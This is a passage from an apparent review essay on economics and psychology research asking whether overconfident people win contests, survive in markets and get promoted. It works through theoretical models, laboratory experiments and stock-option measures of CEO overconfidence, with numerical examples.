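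An optimist wrongly thinks her project tends to improve, so she keeps searching through a larger fall. Optimists find better versions only because they search longer.

Suppose a calibrated entrepreneur does best to quit when her project has fallen $100,000 below her best find. Ignoring any reward for rank, her best find will be worth $100,000 on average, and she will spend $50,000 searching. An optimist who expects her project to improve each month by half the cost of that month's search will wait for a fall of $139,000. Her best find will average $139,000, but she will search for nearly twice as long and spend $96,000, which leaves her with $43,000 instead of $50,000.

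Howes and colleagues compare whole economies in which everyone is equally optimistic. They prove that greater optimism raises the average discovery and widens the gap between the best and worst. The most successful entrepreneurs gain most, because each new best find gives them another chance to go further.

Their example suggests that an optimist would beat a realist to a promotion, although they do not ask this question. If an employer compared only each candidate's best find, the optimist would beat one calibrated rival 58% of the time. Against 19 calibrated rivals, she would win 10.6% of the time, compared with 4.7% for each rival. The employer might not notice that her search had cost more than the improvement was worth. If it subtracted search costs before comparing results, her advantage would be smaller.

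Howes and colleagues find that, among 46 countries, those with more entrepreneurs tend to have more unequal incomes. In a similar comparison, people's belief that they have the ability to start a business predicts entrepreneurship much better than their stated willingness to take risks. These correlations fit the model, but they cannot show that optimism causes either entrepreneurship or inequality.

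### Claiming what others leave alone

Some people win a post because abler candidates never applied. Johnson and Fowler (2011), in *The evolution of overconfidence*, model this kind of advantage as a contest between two individuals over a resource worth r. Each decides whether to claim it. If both do, they fight, each pays a cost c, and the stronger one takes the resource. The payoffs to one of them are:

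| | Rival claims | Rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| She claims and is stronger | r − c | r |
| She claims and is weaker | −c | r |
| She stays out | 0 | 0 |

Each claims if she believes she is stronger, but neither can judge the other exactly. In a simple version, each is equally likely to overrate or underrate her rival, always by the same fixed amount. Suppose everyone judges her own strength correctly except one newcomer, who slightly overrates hers. Her bias changes her decision in only two situations, which are equally common.

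Sometimes she is stronger by just less than the usual error but has overrated her rival. An unbiased person would stay out, but the newcomer claims. Half the time her rival stays out and she gets r, and half the time they fight and she gets r − c, so she gains r − c/2 on average. At other times, she is weaker by just more than the usual error and has underrated her rival. She claims when an unbiased person would not, her rival always fights, and she loses c. Overall, her bias benefits her if

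r − c/2 − c > 0, or r/c > 3/2

Slight overconfidence can therefore spread through an unbiased population if the resource is worth more than one and a half times the cost of a fight. This requires uncertainty, because if everyone could judge strength exactly, an overconfident person would make extra claims only against stronger rivals, who would always fight and win.

In Johnson and Fowler's model, overconfidence helps people by leading them to claim resources that others mistakenly leave to them, not by helping them win fights. This advantage comes from entering the contest, and it probably matters most where candidates lose little by applying for a post and know little about one another. An employer that considered every eligible employee, whether or not they applied, would remove it.

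*Overconfidence in Tullock Contests (2025)* proves that greater overconfidence increases the number of entrants and can deter well-calibrated people from competing. When the overconfident entrants are also less able, they put in less effort once they enter. The winners may then be overconfident mainly because few well-calibrated people took part.

People can also bluff, claiming more than they know they deserve. In *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game*, Li, Szolnoki and colleagues (2016) let overconfidence and bluffing evolve together and find that bluffing tends to reach a higher level. A confident application is therefore poor evidence of what the applicant believes.

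### How the predictions differ

The models disagree mainly because they assume different decisions and different mistakes:

| What contestants choose | Kind of overconfidence | Who does better | When this changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk (Goel and Thakor) | Overprecision | The overconfident | No advantage against a single rival if good and bad luck are equally likely |
| Effort (Santos-Pinto) | Overestimation and overplacement | The slightly overconfident | The bias is strong, or the worker imagines a head start |
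| Risk and effort (Jacober and Santos-Pinto) | Overestimation and overplacement | The calibrated rival | No reversal in the two-person model with bell-curve luck |
| Effort that builds skill (Bastani and colleagues) | Overestimation and overplacement | The overconfident | Equal chances if effort and ability are substitutes; possible reversal if high ability is rare |
| When to stop searching (Howes and colleagues) | Overestimation and overplacement | Optimists make better discoveries on average | Search costs can outweigh the gain |
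| Whether to compete (Johnson and Fowler) | Overestimation and overplacement | The slightly overconfident, if r/c is above 3/2 in the simple version | Fights cost more, or people can judge their rivals exactly |

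## Theory: markets in which overconfident traders survive

Markets can select some kinds of trader over others without a board or anyone else comparing candidates for promotion. If a trader makes money, she has more to trade with, and other people copy her or ask her to invest their savings. If she keeps losing money, she eventually has to stop.

In a 1953 essay in favour of floating exchange rates, Milton Friedman argued that trading losses drive irrational traders out of the market. *The Economic Consequences of Noise Traders* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1987) describes the usual reasoning, which is that people who trade on mistaken beliefs move prices only by buying when prices are too high and selling when they are too low. They therefore lose money to rational traders and eventually leave. If this reasoning is right, overconfident traders should be rare among people with long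 careers, however many start out.

Friedman also concluded that speculation must steady exchange rates. Ljungqvist, in *Destabilizing Exchange Rate Speculation*, gives a counterexample in which speculators make rates more volatile by buying strong currencies and selling weak ones. Other economists have questioned the argument's first step, that mistaken traders lose money.

### Underestimating risk and holding more of it

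Risky assets usually earn more on average than safe ones, because most people want to be paid for bearing risk. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) studies traders who misjudge how widely returns vary. Traders who underestimate this spread, a mistake called overprecision, hold more of the risky asset and so earn a higher average return than rational traders with the same dislike of risk. De Long and colleagues find that these overconfident traders can end up with most of the market's wealth, even though they take too much risk and spend more.

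Suppose that shares earn 6 percentage points a year more than a safe deposit, with a standard deviation of 20%. A calibrated investor is risk-averse enough to keep half her wealth in shares. Other investors are equally averse to risk but underestimate the variance of returns (the square of the standard deviation). Large swings slow the growth of wealth, since a 20% loss takes a 25% gain to undo. They reduce the growth rate by about half the variance of the portfolio's returns.

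| Perceived variance, as a fraction of the true one | Wealth held in shares | Yearly growth above the safe rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (calibrated) | 50% | 2.5% |
| 1/2 | 100% | 4.0% |
| 1/3 | 150% | 4.5% |
| 1/5 | 250% | 2.5% |
| 1/6 | 300% | 0% |

The investor who believes the variance is half its true size has a 79% chance of being richer than the calibrated investor after 30 years and a 93% chance after a century. The investor who believes it is a sixth of its true size borrows so much to buy shares that she typically does no better than she would with a bank deposit.

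These overconfident investors get rich by holding more of an asset that pays everyone who holds it. They have no special insight, and an employer who adjusted returns for risk would not mistake them for better traders.

De Long and colleagues assume that the mistaken traders are too few to affect prices. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2004), in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, drop this assumption. Their irrational trader misjudges how fast the economy will grow, so she is not overconfident about herself, but if she is an optimist she also holds too much of the risky asset. In the long run, a moderate optimist owns nearly everything, while a pessimist or an extreme optimist owns almost nothing. An optimist survives if she overestimates yearly growth by less than

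2(γ − 1)σ²

where γ measures how much traders dislike risk and σ² is the variance of growth. If γ is 3 and the standard deviation is 15%, the limit is 9 percentage points. Ignoring her effect on prices would put it at 27 points. If γ is 1, rational traders already hold the portfolio that grows fastest (in the table, the one with 150% in shares), so any mistake slows growth and the irrational trader always dies out.

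Traders in this model spend nothing until the end. In papers by Sandroni and by Blume and Easley, traders spend as they go and only the rational survive. Kogan and colleagues cite these papers and point out that this result requires the economy's total income to stay within fixed limits.

Irrational traders can also affect prices long after they have lost most of their money. In one of Kogan and colleagues' examples, a pessimist starts with half of all wealth and typically has 1% left halfway through the period. She has bet what remains on a disaster, and these bets still affect share prices because money is worth so much to everyone in a disaster. In *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989), unpredictable traders make prices riskier. This makes rational traders afraid to bet heavily against them, and the unpredictable traders can earn a higher return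 for bearing the risk they created.

### Being known as aggressive

Overconfidence can also change what rivals do. Kyle and Wang (1997), in *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*, study two informed traders who are large enough to move the price. If one of them is known to be overconfident, the other expects her to trade heavily and trades less himself.

Suppose two funds receive the same private information, which, correctly interpreted, implies that a share is worth $12 more than its price. Every 1,000 shares that either fund buys raise the price for both by $1. If both funds' managers are calibrated, each buys 4,000 shares. The price rises by $8, and each fund makes $4 a share, or $16,000.

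Now suppose that one manager is too sure of the information and thinks the share is worth $15 more than its price. Her rival knows this. She buys 6,000 shares and he cuts his purchase to 3,000. The price rises by $9, so she makes $18,000 and he makes $9,000. If both managers are overconfident, each buys 5,000 shares and makes only $10,000. One fund's profit therefore depends on both managers:

| Its own manager | Rival's manager is calibrated | Rival's manager is overconfident |
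|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | $16,000 | $9,000 |
| Overconfident | $18,000 | $10,000 |

A fund earns more with an overconfident manager whatever its rival does, so both funds deliberately hire one for the bias itself, and both earn less than if neither had. Kyle and Wang find the same prisoner's dilemma for some parameter values in their model.

The advantage disappears if the rival doesn't know that the manager is overconfident. He would then buy 4,000 shares, the overconfident manager would buy 5,500, and her fund would make $13,750, less than it would with a calibrated manager. Kyle and Wang's argument therefore applies better to a market with a few large traders who know one another's habits than to one with thousands of anonymous traders.

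### Exploiting other people's mistakes

*On the Survival of Overconfident Traders in a Competitive Securities Market* (Hirshleifer and Luo, 2000) shows that overconfident traders can survive even in a large, anonymous market. The model has one risky asset and three groups of traders. Noise traders buy and sell at random, perhaps because they need cash, and push the price away from the asset's value. Calibrated and overconfident traders see the same informative signal about that value. Overconfident traders overestimate the signal's accuracy (overprecision), so they take larger positions, whether they buy or sell.

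When the signal suggests that noise traders have made the asset too cheap, calibrated traders buy some of it and overconfident traders buy more, so the overconfident traders collect more of what the noise traders lose. For every buyer in this market there is a seller, so the advantage does not come from holding more of an asset with a high average return, as it did in De Long and colleagues' model. However, if too many traders are overconfident, they push the price too far in the signal's direction, and the calibrated traders profit by betting against them.

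Hirshleifer and Luo then let whichever type earns more become more common. In the long run, the overconfident share of these two groups settles at

a²σx²σc²σθ² / (σε² − σc²)

or at 100% if the formula gives more than one. The symbols are:

- a: how much traders dislike risk
- σx²: the variance of noise traders' total demand
- σθ²: the variance of the asset's payoff
- σε²: the true variance of the error in the signal
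- σc²: what overconfident traders believe that variance to be, which is always less than σε²

Suppose a = 1, σx² = 0.5, σθ² = 1 and σε² = 1. If overconfident traders believe the error variance is 0.5, half its true size, their long-run share is one half. If they believe it is 0.25, their share is about 17%, and at 0.1 it is under 6%. If they believe it is at least two-thirds, they replace the calibrated traders entirely. Mild overconfidence does best because it leads traders to exploit noise without overreacting much to the signal.

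The share of overconfident traders also grows when noise trading is more variable or the asset is more volatile. In the example with σc² = 0.5, doubling the variance of noise trading would raise that share from 50% to 100%. Without noise trading, overconfident traders would have nothing extra to exploit and would die out.

### Higher profit, lower utility

Overconfident traders earn more in this model only by taking risks that they would refuse if they judged the signal correctly. Hirshleifer and Luo find that these traders have higher expected profits but lower expected utility, meaning that they are worse off after accounting for their own dislike of risk. The next table shows this for the example with σc² = 0.5. Its last two columns give average profit minus the model's allowance for risk, calculated from the true risk rather than the risk traders perceive.

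| Overconfident share | Calibrated trader's profit | Overconfident trader's profit | Calibrated, allowing for risk | Overconfident, allowing for risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0% | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.13 | −0.03 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Near 100% | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

A lone overconfident trader makes 50% more profit than her rivals but would be better off not trading. When half the traders are overconfident, both types earn the same, and neither becomes more common.

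Overconfidence spreads only because traders copy whoever makes more money, regardless of risk. Hirshleifer and Luo defend this assumption by noting that people who observe someone once learn more about that person's profit than about their risk or utility. If traders copied whoever did better after allowing for risk, overconfident traders would disappear in this example, because they do worse by that standard at every share in the table.

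A board that promotes whoever has the best result also ignores risk, but this helps the overconfident in a different way. In Goel and Thakor's contest, overconfident managers have the same average result as everyone else and win because the very best results usually come from them. Hirshleifer and Luo's overconfident traders earn more on average, so a longer record of profits would make them look even better.

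### Evidence from markets

Wang, Friedman and Bowen, in *Overconfidence and Market Performance*, tested how overprecision affects profits. They recruited 112 people, mostly undergraduates, and had groups of eight trade an asset that would pay either 100 or 300 points. Before trading, each person received a clue about the payoff and stated what they thought the asset was worth. Anyone whose valuation moved further from the midpoint of 200 than the clue justified was overconfident.

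In the most realistic version of the experiment, traders did not know how good other people's clues were. Among experienced traders in this version, each point of exaggeration was associated with 4.3 points less profit. Wang and colleagues report that overconfidence raised experienced traders' profits in two other versions, one in which everyone had a weak clue and one in which traders knew that half the group had better clues than the rest. But these effects are relative to the realistic version. Adding the coefficients gives a gain of only 0.7 points with mixed clues and a loss of 1.4 points with weak ones. The experienced traders took part in just six sessions, and the experimenters had invited only people who had previously done better than average. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that overconfidence raises profits.

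Evidence from private investors also suggests that overconfidence lowers returns. Daniel and Hirshleifer (2016), in *Overconfident Investors, Predictable Returns, and Excessive Trading*, describe Barber and Odean's study of 78,000 clients of an American discount broker in the 1990s. The most active fifth replaced over 20% of their portfolios each month. They earned about as much as the others before costs, but much less after costs. Heavy trading is only indirect evidence of overconfidence, but Daniel and Hirshleifer also cite a Finnish study in which men who had tested as overconfident at 19 or 20 traded more often.

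These losses don't refute Hirshleifer and Luo's model, in which overconfident traders have useful information and pay no commission. The active clients seem to have had no such information, so they more closely resemble the model's noise traders. But the losses show that many people trade too much for years and still stay in the market, so something else must sustain overconfidence.

### Learning to be overconfident

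Daniel and Hirshleifer suggest that overconfidence persists because gains raise people's confidence more than losses lower it. Gervais and Odean (2001), in *Learning to be Overconfident*, model this process over a trader's career. A new trader has to infer his ability from his successes and failures. Because he takes too much credit for the successes, he comes to overestimate his ability. On average, his overconfidence grows early in his career. Later, his longer record is harder to misread, and he gradually recognizes his true ability.

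For example, suppose that half of new traders are able and make money on 70% of their trades, while the rest are ordinary and make money on 50%. After a win, a trader should multiply the odds that he is able by 1.4 (0.7/0.5), and after a loss by 0.6 (0.3/0.5). A biased trader treats losses correctly but multiplies the odds by 1.54 after each win, giving himself 10% too much credit. If he is ordinary and wins exactly half his trades, his beliefs develop as follows:

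| Trades so far | Correct probability that he is able | His own estimate | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | 29% | 40% | 11 |
| 20 | 15% | 31% | 16 |
| 40 | 3% | 17% | 14 |
| 60 | 1% | 9% | 8 |
| 100 | 0% | 2% | 2 |

The error fades only because the bias is mild. If the trader gave himself 20% too much credit for each win, he would become more and more certain of his ability, even while losing as often as he won.

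A researcher who surveys successful traders could easily mistake this process for selection. Suppose two ordinary traders with this bias start on the same day, and after 20 trades one has won 14 times and the other 6. The lucky one is now 95% sure that he is able, when his record justifies only 84%. The unlucky one thinks his chance of being able is 1%, which is almost exactly right. If the firm keeps the first and dismisses the second, the researcher will find overconfident traders among the remaining staff, even though both traders had the same bias.

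Even an unbiased trader with 14 wins would be 84% sure he had an ability that, in this case, he lacks. A researcher who compared successful traders' confidence with their later results could therefore find that many had overestimated themselves, even if all of them had learned from their records without bias.

Comparing traders at different career stages is of limited help in separating learning from selection. In Gervais and Odean's model, overconfidence should be highest a few years into a career and lower among veterans. But if overconfident traders earn more and firms keep the highest earners, veterans should be the most overconfident. Both processes could operate at once and partly cancel out, leaving veterans about as overconfident as newcomers. Separating them would require following the same traders over time to see whether each person's confidence changed or the less confident ones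 left.

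## Experiments on who competes, who is chosen and who takes risks

Unlike researchers who rely on trading records, experimenters can study selection, learning, entry and incentives separately. Many of their experiments examine the decision to enter a contest rather than the contest itself.

### Entering a contest

In 1999, Camerer and Lovallo tested whether overconfidence leads people into business ventures that fail. Each participant had $10 and decided, without knowing what the others would do, whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight firms. The experimenters then ranked the entrants. In a market with four places, the top four entrants earned $20, $15, $10 and $5, the other entrants lost their $10, and participants who stayed out kept their $10.

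If a market fills up, its winners share $50 and each surplus entrant loses $10, so five surplus entrants cancel out the gains. With four places, entrants on average break even if nine enter and lose $1.82 if eleven do.

The ranking was random in half of the rounds and depended on how well people did at puzzles or a quiz in the other half. Because the same people played both kinds of round, a liking for gambles would not explain a difference in entry between the two. Camerer and Lovallo found that people entered more often when skill counted, as they would if they overplaced themselves. Entry was highest in sessions whose participants had signed up knowing that skill would affect their pay. These volunteers seem to have forgotten that their rivals had also volunteered for a contest of skill, a mistake called reference group neglect.

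People might also enter because they expect few rivals, so participants forecast the number of entrants in each round. Someone who enters despite expecting eleven entrants for four places knows that the average entrant will lose money but thinks she will do better. Camerer and Lovallo concluded from the forecasts that overconfidence was the main cause of the excess entry.

Six of their eight sessions included only men. In *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Danková and Servátka (2019) repeated the experiment in New Zealand with 59 men and 59 women, mixing the sexes in every session. They could not reproduce the result, finding only very weak evidence that people entered more when skill counted. Those who had volunteered for a contest of skill entered less often than other participants, mainly because the women in this group did worse than the men on a quiz about sports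 and current events and sensibly stayed out. In a second experiment, the ranking depended on addition, at which men and women did equally well. Again, people entered no more often when skill counted.

The choice of task may matter as much as the mix of participants. In other market-entry experiments, many people entered contests over easy tasks and few entered contests over hard ones, as Moore and Healy's model would predict. If careers work the same way, overplacement should increase the number of applicants for jobs that look easy, but perhaps not for jobs that everyone knows are difficult.

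Grieco and Hogarth suggest that excess entry can occur without overconfidence, because people prefer uncertain bets on subjects they feel they understand. A football fan, for example, might rather bet on a match than on a coin toss with the same odds. They report an experiment that supports this explanation.

People differ widely in their willingness to compete, even when they are equally good at the task. In *Do Women Shy Away from Competition?* (2007), Niederle and Vesterlund first paid participants for each correct answer and then put them in a tournament of four that paid only the winner. Men and women did equally well. When participants chose how to be paid for the next round, 73% of the men and 35% of the women chose the tournament.

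Overconfidence explains part of this gap. *Do Women Shy Away From Competition?*, a summary of the study from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that about 75% of the men believed they had won the earlier tournament, though only about a quarter can have won. Women also overestimated their rank, but by much less. Among men and women with the same beliefs about their rank, the gap in entry was still about 30 percentage points, compared with 38 overall. On these figures, beliefs account for about a fifth of the gap, which is consistent with the "small share" that Niederle and Vesterlund (2005) gave in an earlier version of the paper.

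A fifth may be too low, because a guessed rank is a crude measure of confidence. Two people may both guess that they came first, even if one is almost certain and the other thinks first place only a little likelier than second. If the men who guessed first were typically surer than the women who did, this comparison would count some of the men's overconfidence as a taste for competing.

A gap in entry changes who wins, whatever its cause. If equal numbers of men and women chose as these participants did, and the entrants of both sexes were equally able, men would make up 68% of the entrants. They would win about 68% of the prizes, although the tournament itself gave them no advantage. Overconfident people could likewise become common among winners by entering more often.

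### Impressing the people who choose

Many employers choose leaders partly on how they come across in person, and overconfident people may make a better impression. *Playing the trump card*, a set of five studies by Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues (2019), begins with earlier evidence for this. Reuben and colleagues (2012) studied groups that picked a representative to compete for them, and found that people who overestimated their own past performance were more likely to become the leader. Anderson and colleagues (2012) found that overconfidence can raise a person's status, because observers mistake it for competence when they have no evidence to the contrary.

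This is a selection effect, but unlike the one in Goel and Thakor's model, it does not depend on risk-taking.

Ronay and colleagues measured overconfidence with 24 general-knowledge questions, such as how many days a hen must sit on an egg. Participants chose one of three answers to each question and said how sure they were, from 33% (a pure guess) to 100%. Those who were surer than others with the same number of correct answers counted as more overconfident. Ronay and colleagues call this overprecision, but the measure also captures overestimation, since someone who is 80% sure on average and gets 60% of the answers right has overestimated her score.

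The first study took place at a Dutch recruitment consultancy, where 76 candidates for a leadership position spent a day on interviews, role-play and tests. Consultants rated them on various competencies. More overconfident candidates got higher ratings for leading and deciding (the paper gives the correlation as 0.35 in one place and 0.27 in another). They also got lower ratings for organizing and executing, and their average rating across all competencies was no higher than other candidates'. Ronay and colleagues describe the study as evidence that overconfidence predicts hiring recommendations, but these ratings are not enough to show that.

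The consultants were also poor at spotting overconfidence. They identified only 23 of the 58 candidates whom the quiz classed as overconfident, and they wrongly suspected 10 of the 18 whom it classed as underconfident. Candidates they suspected got lower ratings on average. Recruiters may therefore penalize perceived overconfidence, although these consultants penalized the wrong candidates about as often as the right ones.

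In the second study, 140 students each gave a five-minute talk to a panel, arguing that they were the best candidate for an imaginary leadership job. Students who had been overconfident on the quiz did no better overall or on content, but the panel rated their body language slightly higher. Their mood also held up better under the stress of the talk. Ronay and colleagues suggest that this made them look more assured, but warn that they cannot establish this from their data. Most students underrated their own talks, and those who had been overconfident on the quiz underrated theirs by less. Being too sure of one's general knowledge therefore does not mean overestimating oneself at everything.

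The third study separated the impression candidates made from their qualifications. Ronay and colleagues cut silent 30-second clips from 120 of the talks and paired each clip with a strong résumé and with a weak one. They then asked 725 people online how suitable each candidate was to lead. On a six-point scale, a strong résumé raised the average rating from 3.58 to 4.92. An increase of one standard deviation in overconfidence raised it by only about 0.1.

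Such a small effect could still decide between candidates with similar résumés. Among these candidates, the correlation between overconfidence and rated suitability was about 0.2. If both follow bell curves, the more overconfident of two randomly chosen candidates with equally good résumés would get the higher rating about 56% of the time. This is about the same as the highest chance of winning that overconfidence can produce in Santos-Pinto's contest of effort.

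### When the error comes to light

Overconfidence helped candidates even when their résumés were weak. The benefit was 0.11 points with a weak résumé and 0.07 with a strong one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But a weak résumé shows only that a candidate has achieved little. It doesn't show that the candidate made a false claim, as a 5% return would if a manager had promised 20%.

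Earlier research is mixed on whether people penalize overconfidence once they recognize it. Ronay and colleagues cite 2008 work by Tenney and colleagues in which people disapproved of those they perceived as overconfident. They also cite a 2013 paper by Kennedy and colleagues to suggest that a confident manner may win status and support even from people who recognize it as overconfidence. One possible reason is that people see the confident manner in every meeting, while evidence against it may be rare and have other explanations. If so, being exposed as overconfident should be most damaging in jobs with frequent, clear results.

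In their fourth study, Ronay and colleagues asked 254 Americans about the candidates in the 2016 presidential primaries. People were more willing to vote for candidates who seemed confident, regardless of how competent they thought those candidates were. This evidence is weaker because it concerns perceived confidence rather than overconfidence, and because voters may see candidates they already like as more confident.

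### People who want to be in charge

Employers often choose managers from people who ask for the job. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025), in *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, tested whether such people manage well. They recruited 555 people, mostly graduate students, through the University of Essex. Each participant rated how much they wanted to be a manager from 1 to 10, knowing that managers and workers would earn the same on average. In 20 randomly chosen sessions, the participants who most wanted to be managers got the role (96 people). In the other 19 sessions, managers were picked by lottery (90 people).

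Every manager led four teams in turn, each with two workers. The teams had eight minutes to solve numerical, spatial and analytical problems, and only their lowest of the three scores counted. The manager decided who worked on what. She could see the team's overall score but not which type of problem was limiting it, so she had to keep asking. Because she worked with four randomly assigned teams, Weidmann and colleagues could separate her contribution from her luck in teammates.

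Teams with self-promoted managers scored 0.13 standard deviations lower than teams with lottery managers. Adjusting for differences in skill and background reduced the gap to about 0.10, roughly what a team would lose if its members' average score on an intelligence test were one standard deviation lower. The evidence for the gap is not strong, because chance would produce one at least this large about 9% of the time if there were no real difference. But the experiment does make it unlikely that self-promoted managers are much better than those chosen by lottery.

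After the last round, managers compared their own performance with that of the other managers. *How C-suite leaders can choose better managers and avoid this major pitfall* (McCormick, 2024) reports that 55% of the self-promoted managers rated themselves "better" or "much better", compared with 38% of the lottery managers. Weidmann and colleagues also compared people's self-ratings with their actual contributions and found that those who wanted to be in charge overplaced themselves by 0.41 standard deviations more than those who did not.

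This is an entry effect, which the lottery removes by considering everyone. However, the participants rated themselves after doing the job, so the experiment can't show that overplacement made them volunteer. The volunteers were also more extraverted and more willing to take risks, and more of them were men.

Weidmann and colleagues suspect that the self-promoted managers did worse because they overrated their social skills. Those who described themselves as good with people tended to score lower on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and they tended to be worse managers. But among the managers chosen by lottery, scores on this test were unrelated to performance, which makes it less likely that poor social perception explains the gap.

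An employer could do better by testing for skill. The best predictor of performance among the lottery managers was a game in which players assign imaginary workers to tasks. Using the lottery group, Weidmann and colleagues estimated that if the third of participants with the highest scores in this game became managers, they would perform 0.7 standard deviations better than self-promoted managers. The estimate is based on about 30 people and is probably somewhat too high, because they used the same data to identify this game as the best of four tests. The game also predicted performance among store managers at a South American retailer, though less strongly. There, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with performance 0.19 standard deviations higher.

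Real employers seem to notice good management. Weidmann and colleagues found career histories on LinkedIn for 73 of their managers, who averaged one promotion every four years. Those who had managed one standard deviation better in the laboratory received 0.16 more promotions a year. Self-promoted managers listed more management skills on their profiles than lottery managers (4.1 against 2.4), so they advertised themselves more outside the laboratory too. An overconfident volunteer may therefore gain from putting herself forward and lose from managing badly, and which effect is larger probably depends on how closely her employer examines her performance.

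### Taking risks to climb a ranking

Banks and fund companies constantly rank their staff. *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) studied how this affects investment decisions in experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Professionals who were behind took more risk when they could see a ranking, and also when their pay depended on their rank. Rankings had no effect on the students.

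In one of their online tasks, a computer randomly gave six professionals different amounts of money, from $54 down to $31.50. Each could then take a safe $2.25 or a gamble with a 75% chance of winning $9 and a 25% chance of losing $18. The gamble also earns $2.25 on average, and a player's rank did not affect anyone's pay. The next table shows where the gamble would leave each player if the other five took the safe payment.

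| Starting rank | Starting money | Rank after a win | Rank after a loss | Average rank after the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $54.00 | 1 | 5 | 2.00 |
| 2 | $49.50 | 1 | 6 | 2.25 |
| 3 | $45.00 | 2 | 6 | 3.00 |
| 4 | $40.50 | 3 | 6 | 3.75 |
| 5 | $36.00 | 4 | 6 | 4.50 |
| 6 | $31.50 | 5 | 6 | 5.25 |

Anyone who cares about rank for its own sake has a reason to take risks when behind and play safe when ahead, because the player in last place can only rise and the leader can only fall.

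This effect comes from incentives, not from the selection of overconfident players. The computer assigned the starting ranks at random, so players at the bottom were, on average, as confident as those at the top.

In a follow-up, *Delegated Decision Making and Social Competition in the Finance Industry* (2018), Kirchler and colleagues asked whether professionals would take such risks with other people's money. They ran the online task with 805 American professionals, most of whom invested for real clients who had agreed to bear any losses. As before, professionals who were behind took more risk than their peers when they earned whatever their clients earned, but this effect disappeared when their pay was flat.

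A laboratory experiment with 160 more professionals, each investing €1,000 for each of two clients, had a similar result. A ranking did not change their behaviour when pay was flat, but those who were behind took more risk than those ahead when pay depended on rank. An employer can therefore reduce this kind of risk-taking by changing how it pays people, whereas a smaller prize would not remove the selection effect in Goel and Thakor's model.

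Kirchler and colleagues also surveyed 1,349 people and found that finance professionals cared about outperforming others much more than the general public did, and almost as much as professional athletes. This may be why rankings affected the finance professionals and not the students. The survey cannot show whether finance attracts competitive people or makes people competitive.

### What a direct test would need

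None of these experiments reproduces the contest that Goel and Thakor describe. Camerer and Lovallo's participants chose whether to enter but not how much risk to take after entering. Ronay and colleagues' candidates had no results to show. Kirchler and colleagues' professionals knew the exact odds of every gamble, so nobody could underestimate the risk. In Weidmann and colleagues' experiment, nobody won a second promotion by doing well in the first job.

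A direct test would measure each person's overprecision before the contest, using forecasts about the same kind of gamble they would later face. Participants would then choose projects whose risk they had to estimate for themselves, and the experimenter would promote whoever had the best result. The winners would then compete against one another for a higher post. In a comparison group, everyone would have to take the same risk, so the experimenter could tell whether any advantage of overprecision came from risk-taking.

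Such a test would have to be large. Suppose that results follow a bell curve and that one person in each group takes 1.25 times as much risk as her equally able rivals because she underestimates the risk. In a group of four, she would win 28% of the time instead of 25%. An experimenter would need about 1,500 contests to have an 80% chance of detecting this advantage. In groups of twenty, she would win 8.6% of the time instead of 5%, and the experimenter would need about 330 contests. Either design would have more than 6,000 places to fill in the first round alone, although the same person could fill several. No number of two-person contests would reveal the effect, because extra risk gives no advantage against a single rival.

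## Company records: whether overconfident executives become chief executives

Since the early 1990s, large American companies have replaced their chief executives thousands of times, and public records show who got each job and who else was in senior management. With that many promotions, researchers can detect even a modest advantage for overconfident candidates. They usually judge each candidate's confidence by how she handled her stock options.

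### Stock options as a measure of confidence

A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. An executive usually has to wait a few years before she can use her options, and they typically expire after ten. Suppose she has 100,000 options with a fixed price of $30, and the shares trade at $51 in the fifth year. By exercising the options and selling the shares, she would make $2.1 million. The options are 70% "in the money", because $51 is 70% more than $30. If she waits and the share price falls by 41%, her whole gain disappears.

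An executive cannot sell her stock options, and her job and much of her wealth depend on the company that granted them. If she is risk-averse and has realistic expectations, she should cash in at least some of the options once they are far enough in the money.

In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, Malmendier and Tate (2005) built the late-exercise measure on this reasoning, using records of 477 large American companies from 1980 to 1994. They set the threshold at 67%, which is a share price of $50.10 in the example. An executive has waited too long if the share price is above the threshold in the fifth year and she has exercised none of those options. If she also waits too long with another set of options, Malmendier and Tate class her as overconfident from the first delay onwards.

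The 67% threshold is calculated for an executive with a particular degree of risk aversion and about two-thirds of her wealth in the company. For an equally risk-averse executive with only half her wealth there, the threshold would be 100%, or $60 a share, so she would not yet be late at $51. Malmendier and Tate did not know how much wealth each executive had, so they used one threshold for everyone and repeated the analysis with other thresholds between 50% and 150%.

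They also tried two other measures of overconfidence. The first was whether a chief executive kept an option until its final year. Half of these options were more than 253% in the money, as an option to buy at $30 would be if the share were worth $106. The second was whether, over five years, a chief executive bought the company's shares more often than he or she sold them.

All three measures are meant to detect overestimation, in this case a chief executive's belief that the share price will rise further under her leadership than it will. They are much less suited to detecting overprecision, the error in Goel and Thakor's model, which here means underestimating how much the share price varies. Malmendier and Tate point out that an executive who makes this error will see less value in keeping an option, because options are worth more when prices vary more. Yet she will also see less risk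 in keeping it, so overprecision could make her exercise early or late. If late exercisers win more promotions, that is evidence that people who overrate their company's prospects do so, but only indirect evidence about people who underestimate risk.

### Other reasons for exercising late

Malmendier and Tate doubt that executives keep their options mainly because they know good news is coming. Anyone acting on inside knowledge would sometimes exercise early and sometimes late, but executives who had exercised late before were much more likely to do so again. They didn't profit from waiting, either. Those who held on past the threshold did better only 46% of the time than they would have by exercising in the fifth year and buying an index of 500 large companies.

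A taste for risk is harder to rule out, since an executive who minds risk less has good reason to wait longer before exercising options. Malmendier and Tate reply that a taste for risk would not lead chief executives to keep buying shares in a company they already depend on so heavily. But that argument applies to the share buyers, who were barely more likely than anyone else to be late exercisers (the correlation was 0.06). They also argue that risk-tolerant executives should be more willing to borrow, which would make their companies' investment depend less on cash in hand, whereas investment at late exercisers' companies depended more on it.

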